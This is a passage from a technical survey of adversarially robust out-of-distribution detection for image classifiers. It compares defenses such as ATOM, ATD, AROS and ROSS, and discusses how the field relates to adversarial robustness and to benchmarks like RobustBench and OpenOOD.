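*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, protects only against perturbed OOD pictures. It is based on the observation that most randomly chosen outliers are easy to detect. A detector learns little from web pictures that it already rejects with confidence, so its boundary around the ID data can stay loose. An attacker then needs only a small change to move an OOD picture across that boundary.

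ATOM adds an extra class for OOD inputs, as Nguyen and colleagues had done for fooling images. With K ordinary classes, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(x'+\delta)\Big].$$

The outliers x′ change from one pass through the training data to the next. For CIFAR-10, each pass works as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 web pictures at random and compute the current network's probability of the OOD class for each.
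2. Sort them, with the lowest probabilities first. These are the pictures that look most ID-like to the network.
3. Skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000 as outliers.
4. Train on these together with the ID pictures. In each batch, use PGD to perturb half of the outliers so that the OOD class becomes less probable.

A validation set determined how many pictures to skip, which was half of them for CIFAR-100. Some of the most ID-like web pictures probably show ID objects, which would explain why taking the hardest ones was not best. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into the same problem with this collection.

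On CIFAR-10, ATOM had an AUROC of 99.2% and an FPR95 of 1.7% without an attack, averaged over six OOD datasets. When Chen and colleagues attacked the OOD images, the AUROC fell to 88.9% and the FPR95 rose to 20.6%. ACET, the best of the earlier methods in this test, had an AUROC of 78.1% and an FPR95 of 74.5%. Replacing ATOM's hard outliers with random ones raised its FPR95 under attack by about 24 points, and removing adversarial training raised it by about 79 points, to almost 100%.

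They also tried an attack that needs no gradients. They made 75 damaged versions of each OOD picture, using 15 kinds of naturally occurring corruption at five levels of severity, and kept the version that the detector scored as most ID-like. On CIFAR-10, this raised the FPR95 of softmax confidence to 100%, while ATOM's FPR95 was 25.3%, even though ATOM had not been trained on corrupted pictures. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, the same attack raised ATOM's FPR95 to 93.2%.

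### Why ATOM scored 89% in one paper and 7% in another

Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated such tests at 8/255 with what they call an end-to-end attack. It follows the gradient all the way from the OOD score back to the pixels, through every part of the detector. They attacked ATOM with 100 steps of PGD. Here are the AUROCs from both papers:

| Test of ATOM | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
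| Chen and colleagues, no attack | 99.2% | 93.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, OOD pictures attacked | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, no attack | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, OOD pictures attacked | 44.7% | 72.8% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ID pictures attacked | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, both attacked | 6.7% | 8.5% |

The lowest figures come from an attack that the original paper did not run. ATOM never perturbs ID images in training, so the network isn't trained to keep the probability of the OOD class low around them. Training on perturbed outliers may make this worse. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri's group found that it pulled the boundary tightly around the ID points, which helped slightly against attacks on OOD points but left less room for an ID point to move before the detector rejected it.

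That cannot explain the difference between 88.9% and 44.7% on CIFAR-10, because both groups attacked only the OOD pictures in those tests. The groups used different OOD datasets, and their attacks may have differed in strength. Meinke and colleagues had also broken published ATOM models, using attacks chosen to work even where the confidence is too flat for PGD. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-100, so the choice of data or the particular trained model probably matters too.

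Another defense, by Shao and colleagues, did well in its original test because the attack targeted its classifier rather than its detector. Its AUROC was 79.1% in that test and 81.3% when Azizmalayeri's group attacked the classifier, but it fell to 54.4% when they attacked the detector. The attack on the classifier reduced classification accuracy to 41.9%, while the attack on the detector left it at 77.7%.

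### ATD

After breaking the existing defenses, Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed their own, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD). They thought ALOE worked only if its outliers happened to resemble the OOD inputs that came later, so they wanted more varied outliers. ATD gets them from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce fakes that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real data.

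1. Take a classifier that already has adversarial training and remove its last layer. What remains turns a picture x into a list of robust features, f(x).
2. Have the generator G turn random numbers z into fake features that look ID to the discriminator D.
3. Perturb the ID pictures to make D less sure that they are ID, and perturb a set of real outliers, photographs of food, to make D more inclined to accept them.
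4. Train D to accept the perturbed ID pictures and reject both the perturbed outliers and the fakes. Train G to fool D, and repeat.

The discriminator therefore maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\log \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D(f(x+\delta)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\log\Big(1-\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D(f(x'+\delta))\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big),$$

where α, set to 0.5, divides the weight between real outliers and fakes. The fakes are not perturbed because the generator is already trying to fool the discriminator, and perturbing them as well made the results slightly worse. Generating features is also easier than generating whole pictures.

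The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over eight OOD datasets. The attacks on ATD and ATOM used 100 steps of PGD, while those on the other methods used only 10, so the comparison if anything favours the other methods. HAT is the variant of adversarial training that supplies ATD's features.

| Detector | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
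| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| HAT classifier, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

ATD was the only method whose AUROC stayed above 50% when both in-distribution and OOD pictures were attacked. Without an attack, its AUROC was about five points lower than that of the best undefended detector. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 87.7% without an attack and 55.3% with both kinds of picture attacked, which is not much better than chance. The second-best result came from a classifier trained without any OOD pictures.

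Much of ATD's protection also comes from that classifier. When Azizmalayeri's group replaced the robust features with those of an ordinary network, the AUROC with both in-distribution and OOD inputs attacked fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. When they kept the robust features but left out the adversarial training of the discriminator, it fell to 51.1%. A technique designed to stop attacks from changing a classifier's predicted class therefore contributed more to this detector than any of the parts designed for OOD inputs.

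The evaluation accounted for the defence by attacking the feature extractor and the discriminator together. To check for gradient masking, the researchers also created adversarial images against other detectors and tested ATD on them. If these images had fooled ATD more than the direct attack did, that would have suggested that the direct attack was failing for technical reasons. ATD's AUROC on these images never fell below 86.5%.

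ATD did worse in a later test by Mirzaei and Mathis, whose own detector is described next. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points, attacking both in-distribution and out-of-distribution pictures at 8/255. ATD's AUROC was 37.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 39.0% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Mirzaei and Mathis point out that the original average included easy datasets such as MNIST, whose digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 pictures.

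### AROS

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, wanted to avoid collecting any outliers. Their detector, AROS, also starts from the features of an adversarially trained classifier. They fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and use samples from its outer regions, where ID data are rare, as fake OOD features.

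The unusual part comes next. AROS treats the features as the starting point z(0) of a process that runs over time according to a learned rule h:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z).$$

A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because a process that starts there stays there. If the equilibrium is stable, a process that starts nearby moves back towards it. For example, the one-dimensional rule dz/dt = 3 − z has a stable equilibrium at 3. If an attacker moves the starting point from 3 to 3.4, the error shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.15 after one unit of time and to less than 0.003 after five. AROS is designed to make every training feature, ID or fake OOD, a stable equilibrium, so that the process undoes the attacker's change before the detector computes its score.

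With many features, stability depends on the matrix of derivatives of h at the equilibrium. Small errors die out if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a negative real part. This is guaranteed if each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Mirzaei and Mathis add terms to the loss that are meant to enforce this condition, though one of the terms as printed has the wrong sign and would reward positive entries, presumably by mistake. A final layer with orthogonal weights keeps the ID and OOD equilibria far apart, and its output is the OOD score.

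The theory covers small errors around training features. It does not say how far an attacker can move the features of a new picture by changing its pixels, so AROS has no guarantee of the kind that interval bounds provide, and its robustness has to be measured. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both kinds of picture, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet:

| ID data and OOD data | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, 1,000-step PGD |
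|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, textures | 78.3% | 69.2% |

The best earlier detector in the comparison reached 37.8% on the first of these tasks. On that task, AROS's FPR95 rose only from 39.3% to 45.2% under attack. Without an attack, AROS does less well than undefended detectors such as ATOM, which scored 94.2% on the same task.

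These attacks followed the gradient of AROS's score. AutoAttack lowered the AUROC on the first task to 78.9%, and a version called Adaptive AutoAttack lowered it to 76.4%. Despite its name, Adaptive AutoAttack is a general attack that adjusts its own search, not one designed around this defense's weaknesses.

Mirzaei and Mathis's ablations give some reason to want such an attack. When they trained the system with an ordinary loss in place of the stability terms, the AUROC under attack fell from 80.1% to 17.6%. When they kept the stability terms but took features from a classifier without adversarial training, the AUROC was still 56.7%, whereas ATD's had dropped to 2.9% without robust features. The process may really undo the large changes that an attack makes to such features. But a long computation that pulls nearby points together can also leave an attacker with very small gradients to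 follow, which would make the detector look more robust than it is. AutoAttack normally includes a search that uses no gradients, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Sharpness-aware geometric defense

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Jeng-Lin Li, Ming-Ching Chang and Wei-Chao Chen object to detectors that treat every adversarial example as OOD, because these detectors raise needless alarms over perturbed in-distribution images. Their detector is meant to accept an in-distribution image, such as a dog, even when it is perturbed, and to reject an OOD image, such as a house number, whether or not it is perturbed. They train it without outliers.

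The network maps each picture into two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and learns to group pictures of the same class in both. The ID pictures are perturbed during training by an attack called Jitter, which adds random noise to the quantity it maximizes. Adversarial training tends to produce a "sharp" loss, meaning that a small change to the network's parameters θ makes the loss much larger, and this makes training harder. The method therefore minimizes the worst loss in a small neighborhood of the parameters:

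$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta).$$

This looks like adversarial training, except that it perturbs the network instead of the picture. The paper's version is adapted to curved spaces. The OOD score of a new picture depends on its distance to the k-th nearest training picture in feature space.

At 8/255, the reported results are the best of any method here. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets, the AUROC fell from 95.8% without an attack to 94.7% under 10 steps of PGD, and the FPR95 rose from 22.5% to 28.7%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 87.3% without an attack and 88.1% under PGD.

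That last pair of figures is suspicious, because an attack on the detector should not make it work better. Li, Chang and Chen took their attacks from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and they describe no change that would aim them at the distance-based OOD score. Other figures in the paper also suggest that the attacks were weak against OOD detectors. ODIN, which has no defense, had an AUROC of 55.2% under their PGD attack on CIFAR-10, while Stoica and colleagues measured 5.6% at the same budget when they attacked the OOD pictures. ATOM scored 72.6%, far above the 6.7% that Azizmalayeri's group found when they attacked both in-distribution and OOD pictures.

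The paper does report what it calls adaptive attacks, namely an automatically tuned form of PGD with up to 1,000 steps, and AutoAttack, which left the AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 93.0%. These attacks adapt their step size but still aim to change the image's label. The results therefore support only the claim that such perturbations do not much disturb this detector, which is narrower than the claim the paper makes. The tests do not show how the detector would perform against an attack on its own score.

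### ROSS

All of these defences require training a network, but ROSS, a detector by Stoica and colleagues, works with an existing classifier and any OOD score. It builds on the observation that the scores of OOD pictures tend to change more than those of in-distribution pictures when random noise is added.

1. Make 25 copies of the picture and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the OOD score of every copy, and take the median, m.
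3. Measure how far each score lies from m, and take the median of these distances, σ. A small σ means that the score is stable.
4. If m is above a threshold τ, add a bonus that grows as σ shrinks. The threshold is set so that 95% of ID pictures exceed it.

In symbols, the final score is

$$\min(\tau, m) + \max(0,\, m-\tau)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose that five copies get scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.30. The median is 0.88. The one extreme score has little effect on the median but would pull the average down to 0.77. The distances from the median are 0.03, 0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.58, so σ, the median distance, is 0.02. With τ = 0.6 and λ = 0.05, the final score is 0.6 + 0.28 × 3.5 = 1.58. A less stable picture with the same median and a σ of 0.10 would get 1.02. The threshold τ is needed because some OOD pictures have stable but low scores, which should not be rewarded.

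Stoica and colleagues attacked the ID pictures and the OOD pictures in separate tests, with 40 steps of PGD. Their best base score on CIFAR-10 was fDBD, which estimates how far a picture lies from the boundaries between classes. At 8/255, ROSS raised its AUROC from 35.5% to 59.1% against attacks on ID pictures and from 17.9% to 58.8% against attacks on OOD pictures. ROSS is meant to work about equally well against both, whereas ODIN and PRO move the pixels in one direction and can make detection worse when the attacker pushes the other way. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, for example, PRO raised fDBD's AUROC from 32.9% to 38.8% against attacks on ID pictures but lowered it from 30.4% to 28.4% against attacks on OOD pictures.

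Even so, 59% is only a little better than chance, and the FPR95 was still above 80%. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, every version of ROSS scored below 50%. ATD's comparable figures on CIFAR-10, with one kind of picture attacked, were 83.7% and 86.2%, although the OOD datasets differed. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a first line of defense that needs little computation, and acknowledge that stronger attacks may call for adversarial training. Because the 25 copies can run in parallel, a picture took 11.4 milliseconds instead of 9.6.

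The larger cost is in detection without an attack, and it depends on the amount of noise. These are AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for GEN, a base score computed from the softmax probabilities:

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | OOD pictures attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 (used in the main tests) | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

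The main attacks followed the gradient of the base score, as if the attacker did not know about the noise, the median or the bonus. To attack ROSS itself, Stoica and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies so that the randomness cancels out. They report one setting, with five copies and a budget of 4/255, in which this attack left the AUROC about three points higher than the simple attack did. They argue that averaging gradients helps only when there is much more noise than ROSS uses. That may be right, but their adaptive attack may just have been a poor one. Ma and colleagues had also failed to break their own detector, which others then broke in less than a month.

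## How surveys and research agendas divided the two problems

Research on OOD detectors under attack remained a small area between two much larger ones. Karunanayake and colleagues, who believe theirs was the first survey of the overlap, write that the vast majority of work "operates in silos", on either OOD detection or adversarial robustness. This is their reading of the literature, and they do not count citations between the fields, so the evidence for the separation is mainly researchers' own statements. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still aimed to bring researchers who study distribution shift and those who study AI safety closer together.

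Influential research agendas and surveys put adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection under different headings. Their reasons for separating the two work well for a perturbed image of a dog, which the classifier was trained to recognize, and for an unperturbed image of a house number, which it was not. They work less well for a perturbed image of a house number, which involves both problems.

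### Accidents, attacks and monitoring

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm. One was robustness to distributional change. The paper gave the example of a cleaning robot that damages an office with harsh materials it learned to use on factory floors, or washes an office pet with soap because it has never seen an animal. Such a system should perform well in new surroundings as often as possible, and it should detect when it is performing badly. The second requirement is close to OOD detection, and Hendrycks and Gimpel cited the agenda as motivation for their baseline.

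Attacks on machine learning systems appear only near the end of the agenda, under "security", in a list of related topics that also includes privacy, fairness and policy. This is because the agenda focuses on accidents, and attackers cause harm intentionally. But Amodei and colleagues also worried that a learned safety check might fail silently on unfamiliar data, which can also happen when an attacker chooses the data.

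*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes both problems in its main list, but under different headings. Adversarial robustness is under "Robustness", which covers withstanding hazards, and OOD detection is under "Monitoring", which covers identifying them. Ignorance of the other field cannot explain this choice, because Hendrycks had co-written the OOD baseline and an early paper on detecting adversarial images, and Carlini had broken ten detectors of adversarial examples.

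Their headings, "Robustness" and "Monitoring," depend on what a system should do about a hazard, and attackers appear under both. "Robustness" also covers rare natural events, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt, while "Monitoring" covers malicious users who try to evade an anomaly detector. Malware detection is an example under both headings. When *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarized the agenda, it included both adversaries and OOD situations under robustness.

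Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues also thought researchers might be able to unify adversarial robustness with robustness to unusual events. They suggested trying "detecting adversarial anomalies", a category that would include the perturbed house number. They made this suggestion in the last sentence of their discussion of adversarial robustness and did not repeat it in their directions for anomaly detection.

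### Changes of meaning and changes of appearance

OOD researchers came to use a more formal division. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes data as pairs of an input X and a label Y. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but keeps the same classes. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs might be given a drawing of one. Semantic shift changes P(Y) by introducing new classes, such as house numbers in this example, and this changes P(X) as well.

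Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift, along with changes in style. Researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a classifier still gives the right label. A classifier has no right label to give for a new class, so it "should not make any prediction".

Karunanayake and colleagues chart inputs along two axes, covariate shift and semantic shift. Adversarial examples lie on the covariate axis, closest to the training data because their perturbations are so small, and new classes lie on the semantic axis. Adversarial OOD inputs have both kinds of shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) also treats the shifts as independent axes, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) still organizes the subject around them.

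Detectors do not follow this division in practice. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing methods rely mostly on changes in appearance, although their designers meant them to find new classes. They can therefore reject a picture of a dog in an unfamiliar style. A high AUROC for SVHN may likewise result largely from how Street View pictures look.

Yang and colleagues' survey is not entirely consistent about adversarial examples. It also lists adversarial defense as an application of "sensory anomaly detection", which flags inputs that look abnormal although their class is familiar, such as forged artworks. By that definition, a detector should flag a perturbed image of a dog. Yang and colleagues complain that five related topics, including novelty detection and open set recognition, have developed in isolation, but they do not include adversarial robustness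 among the five.

### Whether to classify or reject

These texts suggest an argument for studying the two problems separately, with different methods. A system should classify an adversarial example, which has a correct label, but reject an OOD input, which has none. An attacker also looks for the worst-case input, whereas naturally occurring OOD inputs represent an average case.

The difference in labels is real, but it depends on what a picture shows, not on whether someone has altered it. The system should still reject a perturbed house number, so research on attacks against a whole system has to cover rejection too.

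Some defenses also reject perturbed pictures of dogs, and the two fields judge this differently. Tramèr defines a detector as robust if it either rejects the perturbed picture or classifies it correctly. In robust OOD detection, as Karunanayake and colleagues define it, the system should pass the perturbed picture on to the classifier. A detector that accepted every clean picture of a dog and rejected every perturbed one could fully meet Tramèr's definition, but it would be wrong on every perturbed picture under the other.

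The right standard depends on how much harm a refusal does, which is represented by t in Chow's rule from 1970. A refusal does little harm if a person can look at the picture, but a car cannot stop at every suspicious road sign. Yang and colleagues allow for such differences when they suggest that OOD detection should find inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They note that a cautious medical system might reject anything that deviates from its training data, even if the class is familiar.

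### Worst cases and average cases

An ordinary OOD test measures average error on a fixed set of images, while an attack replaces each image with the most harmful version within the perturbation budget. The two error rates can be very different, as the results for ATOM and other detectors show.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain the difference by who moves first. If the attacker must choose a procedure before the defender builds a detector, the attacks follow a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them, much as with any OOD dataset. If the defender moves first, the attacker can tailor each input to the finished detector, and there is no fixed distribution to learn. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules about who moves first might have prevented the cycle in which Carlini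 and Wagner broke one published detector after another.

The order of moves matters in the same way for a perturbed picture of a dog and a perturbed picture of a house number. The perturbed house number belongs with the perturbed dog if pictures are grouped by whether there is an attacker, but with the plain house number if they are grouped by label. The argument for separate fields depends on these two groupings being the same, which is true only as long as nobody attacks an OOD input.

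Very bad cases can also arise naturally. Karunanayake and colleagues cite a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They call this a natural adversarial example, although nobody designed it to fool the car.

### Whether small-perturbation attackers are realistic

Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues questioned the usual assumptions about attackers. They defined an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however different it looks from an ordinary input. They found that well over fifty papers on defenses used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small limit.

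"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling case of a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the cropping. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A thief can hold anything in front of a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition. Real attackers thus have little reason to stay close to an in-distribution image, and some could use an out-of-distribution input from the start.

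Defenses against small changes may not help against people who make other kinds of changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew randomly oriented lines across digits, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

An attacker can even submit unaltered pictures until the network makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to this attack because it tends to increase errors on unaltered pictures. OOD detectors have the same weakness, since those that rely on softmax confidence often fail to flag even unperturbed pictures of house numbers.

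The paper gives a practical reason for limiting attacks to small changes. If a change is small enough, the picture keeps its label, and researchers can score the classifier's answer automatically. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. The reason is weaker for OOD inputs, because a picture of a house number can change a great deal without becoming a picture of a dog or a truck. Karunanayake and colleagues also point out that attackers don't need to limit their changes to OOD inputs, although most tests of robust OOD detection impose a limit. This difference between the problems suggests that the usual tests of attacked detectors are too easy.

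Goodfellow dissented from part of the paper he co-wrote. He argued that predictable errors, which an attacker can find and repeat, matter more than their share of all possible inputs suggests, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose that an attack always fools an ordinary network with 95.2% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network gets 87.3% of clean pictures and 45.8% of attacked ones right. If a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, the defended network makes fewer mistakes when

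$$87.3\,(1-q) + 45.8\,q > 95.2\,(1-q),$$

which means that q has to exceed about 15%.

Others defended the small budget on different grounds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three reasons to study adversarial examples, which are to improve security, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress in machine learning in a way that accuracy does not. It concedes that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, accept much of the criticism. Early research dealt with spam filters and malware detectors, which by definition have opponents, whereas a program that recognizes objects may have none. They still favor keeping the usual norms for experiments, because no method is fully robust even to these simple changes and a more complicated measure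 is unlikely to make the problem easier.

Later papers rely on the same justification. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) argues that worst-case tests of a self-driving car are useful even if nobody would try to make it crash. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that worst-case robustness is a property of the network itself and doesn't depend on how good any particular attack is.

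This is a good reason to study small perturbations, but it undermines the division between problems caused by attackers and problems that arise naturally. If worst-case behavior matters even without an attacker, it matters for OOD detectors too. Meinke and Hein argued this when they called for worst-case tests of OOD detection.

### Adversarial examples as ordinary errors under noise

Worst and average cases are also connected mathematically. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a picture. Suppose that a linear classifier gets a share μ of these noisy copies wrong. The Euclidean distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

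$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a share μ of a standard normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1%, it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore only 0.23 away.

The noisy copies are much farther from the original. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the typical distance is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. An error rate of 1% under this noise implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues found that real networks came close to this prediction, although an adversarially trained network had errors somewhat farther away than predicted. On this account, adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from a classifier that makes some mistakes under noise.

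A theorem about Gaussian distributions extends part of the result to every classifier. If the error rate under noise, μ, is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem holds for any set of pictures, so it should also apply to the set that an OOD detector accepts, though Ford and colleagues do not apply it this way. If a detector wrongly accepts 1% of the noisy copies of a house number at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of a picture it accepts, so a small further change can be enough to fool it.

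The experiments only partly supported the connection. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy and blurred pictures, but under the most severe change of contrast it was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. Several earlier defenses that stronger attacks had since broken did not improve accuracy under noise. Testing them on noisy pictures, which is far easier than designing a new attack, would have given an early warning that they were weak.

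Ford and colleagues wrote that researchers studying adversarial examples and those studying corrupted images were working on "essentially the same problem". Because Ford and colleagues assumed throughout that corruption leaves the correct label unchanged, their results connect two kinds of covariate shift but have little bearing on detecting new classes.

### Whether the problems need different methods

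Adversarial robustness and OOD detection have different goals but can share techniques, such as the adversarial training used in ATD and RATIO. However, adversarial training made ordinary OOD detection worse in Krumpl's comparison, so a method that helps with one problem needs to be tested separately on the other.

Karunanayake and colleagues propose a system that combines two specialized methods, an OOD detector and an adversarially trained classifier, so that an attacker has to get past both. They expect even a simple detector to catch many adversarial examples, but acknowledge that an attacker can evade a detector based on confidence, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown in 2016. The combination therefore makes an attack harder only if the detector itself withstands attack.

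Naveen Karunanayake, the survey's first author, also kept the methods apart in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Perspectives on Deep Neural Network Robustness*. After surveying the overlap, the thesis introduces a measure of how vulnerable individual inputs are to adversarial perturbations. The measure is based on the gradient of the classifier's loss and can also make some attacks more effective. For OOD detection, the thesis introduces two separate methods, ExCeL and CRAFT. Both use the order in which a network ranks the classes, which is more consistent for ID inputs than for OOD ones. ExCeL adds this information to an existing classifier's score, while CRAFT uses it to fine-tune the network.

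## Benchmarks that measured the two problems apart

By 2023 each field had a standard benchmark: RobustBench for adversarial robustness and OpenOOD for OOD detection. Even Karunanayake and colleagues, whose survey is about the overlap between the fields, refer readers to a separate leaderboard for progress on each problem. RobustBench does not rank classifiers by how they handle OOD inputs, and OpenOOD does not test detectors on adversarially perturbed inputs. A method for both problems therefore gets two unrelated scores, neither of which measures whether it can reject an OOD input that has been perturbed.

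The people who built the benchmarks knew the overlap well. Vikash Sehwag and Matthias Hein, who had both studied attacks on OOD inputs, helped create RobustBench. Yixuan Li worked on ALOE and ATOM and later on both versions of OpenOOD. The separation seems to come more from a benchmark's need for a test that anyone can repeat on many models.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

By the time Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defenses worked. Researchers usually tested their defenses with attacks they chose themselves. RobustBench instead runs the same attack on every entry.

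That attack is AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. It combines four attacks and leaves the user nothing to tune:

1. PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
2. The same PGD with a loss that stays the same if the network multiplies all its class scores by a constant.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
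4. Square Attack, which works from the network's outputs and needs no gradients.

The loss in step 2 closes a loophole. If z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If a network scores a picture 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, the loss in step 2 is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this loss unchanged, but it pushes the softmax probability of "dog" so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss practically vanishes, and ordinary PGD has no direction to follow.

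Each of the four attacks runs only on the pictures that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures, with no picture in common. The average robust accuracy over the two attacks is 60%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture leaves the classifier correct on only 20%. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages.

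AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times. Square Attack had already beaten the gradient-based attacks by more than 10 points on this network, which was a warning sign because an attack with less information should not do better. RobustBench now flags any entry on which Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished.

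To enter, researchers need a public paper describing the defense, and they normally have to share the trained network with the organizers. The network must give the same output every time, generally have nonzero gradients, and not run an optimization while it classifies. These rules exclude defenses that AutoAttack cannot test reliably. Attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a leaderboard that instead limits the Euclidean size of the change to 0.5. Other leaderboards show average accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures.

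Every test picture belongs to one of the training classes, and only the right class counts as correct. A system that rejects a perturbed picture of a dog therefore gets no credit, although it would satisfy Tramèr's definition of a robust detector.

Croce and colleagues tested OOD detection in one analysis in their paper, using softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, SVHN and a set of textures. Networks adversarially trained against changes limited in size at each pixel did worse than ordinary networks. Those trained against changes limited in Euclidean distance did about as well as ordinary networks, and the RATIO network from Augustin's group did better. The analysis did not include attacks on the OOD images, and OOD detection did not become part of the ranking.

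In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained networks across the four leaderboards for attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 had risen from 66.56%, when Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, to 75.28%. The newest of the 98 networks on that leaderboard dated from 2024, which suggests that new entries had slowed or stopped.

Bunzel mainly complains that papers on robust classifiers rarely say how accurate an ordinary network would be. Depending on the leaderboard, the robust networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. RobustBench lists accuracy on unaltered pictures, so readers can work out this loss of accuracy, but it has no column for the damage to OOD detection that Krumpl and colleagues measured.

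### OpenOOD

*OpenOOD* began with a similar complaint about OOD detection research. Some researchers reported results only for the datasets where their method did well. They also prepared images in different ways. Scores on some tests had already passed 99%, so further gains meant little.

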